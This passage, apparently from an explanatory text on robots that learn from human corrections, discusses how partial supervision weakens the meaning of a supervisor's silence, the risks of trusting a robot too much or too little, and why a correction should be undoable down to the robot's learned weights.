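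False confidence can then affect what the robot learns next. The attentive supervisor in the earlier example caught 90% of bad runs and interrupted 5% of good ones, so their silence cut the odds that a run was bad by 89%. If that supervisor comes to trust the robot and watches only half of its runs, chosen at random, they will catch 45% of the bad ones and interrupt 2.5% of the good ones, and their silence will cut the odds by only 44%. A robot that still treats silence as strong approval will become too confident in whatever it has learned, including the tilt.

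Too little trust causes a different problem, because a nervous owner who keeps grabbing the arm gives the robot more corrections, and each one may teach it something the owner didn't intend. Whether people trust the robot too much or too little, the best protection is an accurate idea of what it has learned, even if that lowers their trust.

### Making corrections reversible

In 2015, Todd Kulesza and colleagues included reversibility among their principles for software that people can correct and personalise. If a correction makes things worse, the person should be able to undo it.

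For a robot, this has to include the learned state. A command that returned the arm to its old path but left the new weights in place would itself give people a false sense of control. Recalculating the weights without the unwanted push or rolling a neural network back to its earlier weights would meet the requirement.

Being able to undo a correction can help people find a hidden lesson as well as remove it. A robot that keeps both its old and corrected versions could simulate the same delivery with each, first carrying an empty cup and then a full one. The owner could compare the movements before the robot carried real coffee, and keep the correction only if they liked its other effects.
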